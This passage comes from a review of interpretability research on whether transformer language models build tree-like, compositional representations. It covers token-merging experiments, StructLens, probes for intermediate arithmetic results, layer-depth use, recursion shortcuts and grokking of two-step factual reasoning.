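Merging usually did less damage in later layers, but there was no single layer at which it became harmless. When Aljaafari and colleagues merged whole phrases, which they identified with a parser, performance dropped sharply on the synonym and general-term tasks. They conclude that composition is spread across the network's layers and that the models don't reliably build a hierarchy of constituents.

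They suggest that training on next-word prediction favours delaying the combination of words. A model can merge two vectors without loss if they carry much the same information, but tokenization tends to produce neighbouring tokens that share little information, so the model would need several layers to combine them. This explanation fits the greater damage in early layers, but so do others. For example, an error introduced early has more layers in which to grow.

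Their control experiment supports a more favourable reading. They fine-tuned three models and compared merging the pieces of real words with merging random groups. Merging random groups lowered accuracy by 8 to 55 points more than merging real words did. A quarter of the way through GPT-2 large, accuracy was 92% after merging real words and 37% after merging random groups. However, this control used only words, and a word split into pieces is a much simpler unit than a phrase like "the dogs that do wait".

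Merging is also a stricter test than tree-likeness requires. A transformer can compute a vector for "red apples" and still keep separate vectors for "red" and "apples" that later layers use, and merging destroys those separate vectors. Tree projection only tests whether the vectors of a phrase depend on words outside it, so a model could pass that test and still fail the merging test. The drops are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that a phrase becomes a single interchangeable unit at some layer than against the idea that the model computes phrases from their parts.

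### Contiguous spans in the middle layers

In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) started from the model's vectors instead of a parser's constituents. At each layer, they formed a tree by linking every token to the earlier token with the most similar vector. They then calculated what share of the tree's connected four-token fragments were unbroken stretches of text.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, this share rose from the lower layers to the middle of the network and fell again towards the top. It was smaller when Sakajo and colleagues shuffled the text, so the pattern depends on natural word order. Nandi and colleagues had found that trees were clearest in the middle layers of a model they trained with correct parses. The Llama and Qwen results are a hint that ordinary models also organise neighbouring words most strongly in their middle layers.

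However, some unbroken stretches, such as "Apples are", are not constituents. If every token is linked to the one just before it, all the fragments are unbroken and the score is perfect, even though the tree groups nothing. A high score could therefore mean only that neighbouring words have similar vectors. Sakajo and colleagues deliberately avoided using linguists' trees, so their measure can't distinguish this similarity from real phrase structure.

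Sakajo and colleagues also followed OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, through pre-training. Fragments of three tokens became common earlier than fragments of five, and the share of unbroken fragments in the middle layers rose most sharply late in training. They saw no matching change in the loss or in benchmark scores. This late internal change without a change in loss resembles structural grokking, but no test showed that the model had switched from one rule to another.

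### Which claims the evidence supports, and whether size matters

The deletion study gives evidence about behaviour, while the probe and StructLens results concern representation. The experiments that swap vectors or disable neurons link a representation to its effects on other vectors (Chen and Chin) or on answers (Sankaranarayanan and colleagues). Merging comes closest to testing computation, but it tests whether a phrase can replace its parts, not whether the model builds the phrase from those parts alone. Measuring span contextual invariance layer by layer in one of these models would address that question more directly.

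The evidence is mixed on whether these effects strengthen with model size, as they should if models become steadily more tree-like as they grow. The gap in accuracy between hierarchical and linear grammars was wider in larger models, which Sankaranarayanan and colleagues take as a possible sign of specialisation. But the separate neurons were clear in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and missing from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

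In Chen and Chin's study, the differences between the three questions appeared at every model size. The five models that failed part of the causal test included both the smallest and the largest Gemma models. Aljaafari and colleagues report that merging harms larger models more, citing a drop of 13.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model against 10.0 for the 1.5-billion one. But they also found that it harmed the 3-billion-parameter Llama model more than the 8-billion one.

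Comparisons between models of different sizes are unreliable because the models often also differ in their training text and in how they split words. Among these studies, only Sankaranarayanan and colleagues examined the internals of any model with more than 27 billion parameters, and their largest had 70 billion.

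## Do the findings carry over to reasoning, arithmetic and other nested tasks?

Arithmetic expressions nest much as sentences do, but each part has a known value, so it is easier to spell out what a tree-like computation would involve. For (2 + 3) × (4 + 1), a model that works from the bottom up would find both sums first and multiply them afterwards:

```
earlier layers:    2 + 3 = 5      4 + 1 = 5
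later layers:      5 × 5 = 25
```

Neither sum depends on the other, so a transformer can compute both in the same layers, at different positions in the text. The product needs both results, so it has to be computed in later layers. In (((2 + 3) × 4) + 1) × 6, each operation after the first needs the result of the one before it, so this expression takes four rounds instead of two, although it has only one more operation. The number of layers therefore limits how deep an expression a transformer can solve this way in a single pass. A model that writes down its working can solve deeper expressions, because each new word takes another pass, which can use the results written so far.

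Small encoders became more tree-like as they learned the nested list commands of M-PCFGSET, but this doesn't show whether they computed the inner lists first.

### Inner results in pre-trained models

In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) looked for inner results, such as the 9 in 2 + 3 × 3, inside a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. Their expressions had three numbers and two operations. They mainly used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the vector at an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. In 63.6% of the 4,401 prompts that the model answered correctly, the inner result was the top prediction at some layer, always between layers 16 and 27.

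A linear probe could predict the inner result much earlier, just after the first layer. At least for sums, this is limited evidence that the model has computed the result, because a linear probe that can read 3 and 4 from a vector can add them itself. The lens results are better evidence, but it would help to know how often the lens shows 5, the result of wrongly adding 2 + 3 first. Expressions with two operations also can't show whether a model computes two sums in parallel.

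Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, reached a more negative conclusion. They reasoned that if a model solves a problem by combining the answers to its parts, it should use more layers for problems with more steps and carry out later steps in later layers. They found neither pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.

One experiment replaced a single word's vector at a single layer with an uninformative average and measured how much the answer changed. This shows up to which layer the model needs that word. If the model worked through a calculation step by step, it should need the numbers for the last step until a later layer than the numbers for the first. But Llama 3.1 8B needed all the numbers until about the middle of the network and hardly any after that. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, though the second half of the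 network again seemed to contribute little. The layers that influenced later predictions were also typically no deeper for harder maths problems or for factual questions with more steps.

When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B for the earlier words of a text, the predictions for later words barely changed. They conclude that these layers mostly refine the prediction of the next word and don't produce results for later use.

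The claim about pre-trained transformers is supposed to cover these models, yet they don't seem to use more layers on more deeply nested problems. The evidence has gaps, since most of the measurements use ten school maths problems, and a problem's difficulty is only a rough guide to how deeply it nests.

### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

A small model trained on a single task can use its layers in a much more orderly way. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to one of its leaves. The model received a list of the tree's links and had to write the path node by node. It couldn't write down any working, so it had to work out which branch led to the goal before taking its first step. It got 99.7% of the paths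 right on 15,000 new trees.

The model works backwards from the goal. Its first layer adds information about each node's parent to that node, and each later layer looks up one parent. If the path is root → 4 → 9 → goal, layer 2 finds node 9 and layer 3 finds node 4, which is the correct first step from the root. Six layers therefore allow five steps up the tree.

To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of a layer's attention head with the output the same head gave for a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the head only passes on that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five steps, the model performed almost as well as before.

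For longer paths, the model also climbs from several other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions whose words it no longer needs and joins them later. If that isn't enough, it falls back on a rough heuristic that favours child nodes with children.

This is good evidence that a transformer can move up a tree one level per layer. But the model follows a single chain of parents and never has to compute a node's value from both of its children, as a tree-structured network does. It comes closest when it joins partial paths. A transformer also doesn't need this depth if it can write out its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that first write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

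Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, tested whether layers take on different roles in transformers trained on the random hierarchy model, the family of artificial grammars that Parley also used. Liu scored each layer by how much its attention varied with the symbols' places in the tree. On sequences that used familiar rules but had different statistics, the score was highest in the first layer of left-to-right models and in the sixth and last layer of models that fill in hidden symbols.

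Liu takes this to mean that one specialised layer performs most of the composition. If every layer handled one level of the tree, the scores should be more evenly spread. But the score depends entirely on attention, which Wen and colleagues showed can be a poor guide to what a transformer computes. In the left-to-right models, the average score also fell slightly while generalisation was improving.

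### Tree distances in models that reason in writing

A model that writes out its reasoning might still arrange its vectors like the tree it is reasoning about. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this on six Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, three of them trained to write out their reasoning before answering. Each prompt showed a tree with three or seven numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes by way of a third.

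One probe used the vectors at the nodes in the written answer to estimate how many links separated two nodes, much as the structural probe does for words. Another used them to estimate each node's depth. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the distance probe worked well, especially when the model's answer was right. The depth probe was weaker, with a correlation of 0.37 at its best layer. The distance probe also worked on larger trees than those it was trained on, but the depth probe did poorly on them.

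Dawes and colleagues then removed the probes' six dimensions from the model's vectors and tested it again. Accuracy dropped about as much as when they removed the six directions in which the vectors varied most during the model's written reasoning. So the model depends on the dimensions the probes found, but it depends about as much on others.

Word order may be a simpler explanation for the distance result. Half of the prompts asked for a single shortest path, and on such a path the number of links between two nodes always equals the number of steps between them in the written answer. A probe that used only word order would get all these distances right. The control, which shuffled the nodes' places in the tree, doesn't rule this out. Only paths that double back can distinguish tree structure from word order. Dawes and colleagues show several where the vectors still resemble the tree, but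 they chose these examples for their quality. Word order could also explain why distance carried over to larger trees better than depth did.

The signal was weaker in ordinary reasoning. For school maths problems, Dawes and colleagues had another language model judge which steps in a written solution depended on which. The probes' estimates correlated with these judgements at 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Removing the distance dimensions lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing random dimensions lowered it by 2.7. On questions about the common ancestor of two nodes, removing the probes' dimensions made many right answers wrong, but accuracy didn't change because it also corrected enough wrong answers.

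Even a strong signal would show only that the vectors reflect how the steps depend on each other. The model could have computed that structure over successive forward passes as it generated the text.

### Shortcuts in place of recursion

A recursive procedure solves a problem by applying itself to smaller parts of it. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on tasks with a simple recursive solution, then worked out what the models had learned instead.

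One task was to add one to a binary number. The recursive rule looks at the last digit and changes a 0 to 1 and stops, or changes a 1 to 0 and repeats the process on the digits before it. This turns 1011 into 1100. The model instead learned to copy everything before the last 0, write a 1 and fill the remaining places with 0s. That gives the same answer for 1011, but it can't work for 1111, which has no 0 and needs an extra digit. Zhang and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on numbers with no 0, and it failed on all of them. In 91% of its failures, it wrote one 0 too few.

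The other task was to list the letters in a tree. In one version, the root comes before its branches, so a tree with "a" at the root, "c" on the left and "t" on the right gives a, c, t. The models did this well on new trees. In the other version, the root comes between its two branches, giving c, a, t, and the models failed completely. The input already lists each root before its branches, so the first version only requires a model to copy the letters and skip the brackets.

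Models did well when they had to carry out only one step of the procedure at a time, but when they had to do two or three at once, they learned different tricks for different depths. A follow-up, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect at Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), also describes the learned algorithm as fixed in depth and lacking recursion. The depth limit isn't surprising, since no four-layer model could recurse without limit. The separate tricks are stronger evidence against tree-structured computation, because a tree-structured network applies the same function h at every level.

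In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) similarly proposed, after testing the large models of the time, that transformers recognise fragments of calculations they have seen and join them together, without learning the general method. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. After training on 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Including written working in the training data didn't change this.

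"Faith and Fate" also tested for grokking. It trained GPT-3 on multiplication for 420,000 steps, continuing long after accuracy had levelled off on the problem sizes seen in training, and found no improvement on larger problems. The run cost $50,000, which made training for much longer impractical.

These scores are out of date for leading models. Training models to reason in writing has raised scores substantially, even for small models. On the tree paths of Dawes and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gave the exact answer 88.5% of the time, compared with 17.9% for an older Qwen chat model of the same size. This counts against Dziri and colleagues' suggestion that producing one word at a time is a fundamental obstacle, but it doesn't show that a single pass can now handle deeper nesting.

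### Grokking two-step reasoning

Dziri and colleagues found no grokking on multiplication, but *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports it on simpler problems that require combining two facts. Wang and Yue's team trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts and conclusions that follow from them, without written intermediate steps.

In the composition task, a model had to chain two facts. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it had to complete "Barack's wife was born in". In the comparison task, it had to say, for example, which of two people was younger, given their ages. The training data contained every individual fact, but 5–10% of the facts were never used in its two-fact conclusions. The out-of-distribution test used conclusions drawn from those facts.

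On composition, training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps. At that point, the model got at most 9.2% of new conclusions from the other facts right. This figure approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps, but accuracy on the held-out facts was still zero after 2 million steps. On comparison, the model also generalised late, but it handled the held-out facts too.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens and swapped vectors between runs on different inputs. In the composition task, the lower layers look up Barack's wife and store "Michelle" in the middle of the network. The upper layers then look up when Michelle was born. "Michelle" was already present in the middle layers before grokking began, but the second lookup formed late.

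Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't use a fact stored in the lower ones and need their own copy. Training favors storing that copy only if the fact serves as the second step of some conclusion. If "Michelle was born in 1964" appears in the training data only on its own, the upper layers won't store it.

In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both ages at the same time, each at the position of the person's name, and the upper layers compare them. The model needs to store each fact only once, so it can use the held-out facts as well as any others.

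Comparison is therefore structured like (2 + 3) × (4 + 1), with two independent parts and a final step that combines them. Composition is more like ((2 + 3) × 4), where one step needs the result of another. An ordinary transformer has to learn the same fact again for each depth at which it might need it, but a tree-structured network doesn't because it has a single h. When Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, the model did learn to compose the held-out facts, though more slowly than the other facts.

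They explain the late shift by efficiency, as Varma and colleagues did for arithmetic. In one setting, the training data contained 40,000 facts and 342,000 conclusions. A model that memorises everything has to store all 382,000 items, while one that looks up two facts in turn needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. The speed of grokking depended on the ratio of conclusions to facts, not on the size of the dataset. With 18 conclusions per fact, the delay disappeared, and the model generalised almost perfectly before its training accuracy had levelled off.

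### Does a grokked circuit work with new facts?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether a model that has grokked composition can apply it to facts it learns later. They used the same kind of data but tested only transformers whose layers share weights, because ordinary ones can't compose held-out facts.

They first varied how often the held-out facts appeared in two-step training questions and used the logit lens to check whether the model found the linking entity ("Michelle" in the example) before reaching its answer.

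| Held-out facts in two-step training questions | Test questions with those facts | Linking entity in the middle layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | Right after about 1 million steps | Found |
| As the first step and as the second | Right within 300,000 steps | Found |
| As the second step only | Right, after a delay that looks like grokking | Not found |

The model in the second row reached the same solution as the grokked one in less than a third of the time. He and colleagues conclude that the model forms the two-step path early, using facts that appear in many conclusions, and connects the remaining facts to it during the long delay. In their view, grokking therefore doesn't create a new way of reasoning. The last row shows that a late rise in accuracy can also come from a different mechanism, which they call "fake grokking".

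They then trained the models further on 2,000 new facts, some of the old facts, and the two-step questions that could be answered from those old facts. When a question used a new fact first and an old one second, the models that found the linking entity could answer almost immediately. When the new fact came second, they still found the linking entity but couldn't give the right answer without another long period of training or many more examples. The "fake grokked" model learned the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

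It isn't obvious why the second step should fail when the layers share weights. The model may learn a new fact about Michelle from the vector for the word "Michelle", and the vector it computes for Barack's wife may be too different to retrieve that fact. A tree-structured network could have this problem too if its vector for a phrase differed from its vector for a single word with the same meaning.

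Late generalisation in these experiments therefore produces a circuit that works for the facts and positions the model has practised, but only partly for new ones. Comparison is the main exception, since the model could compare facts that were never compared in training. But the facts themselves were in the training data from the start, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the circuit could be used for any other task.
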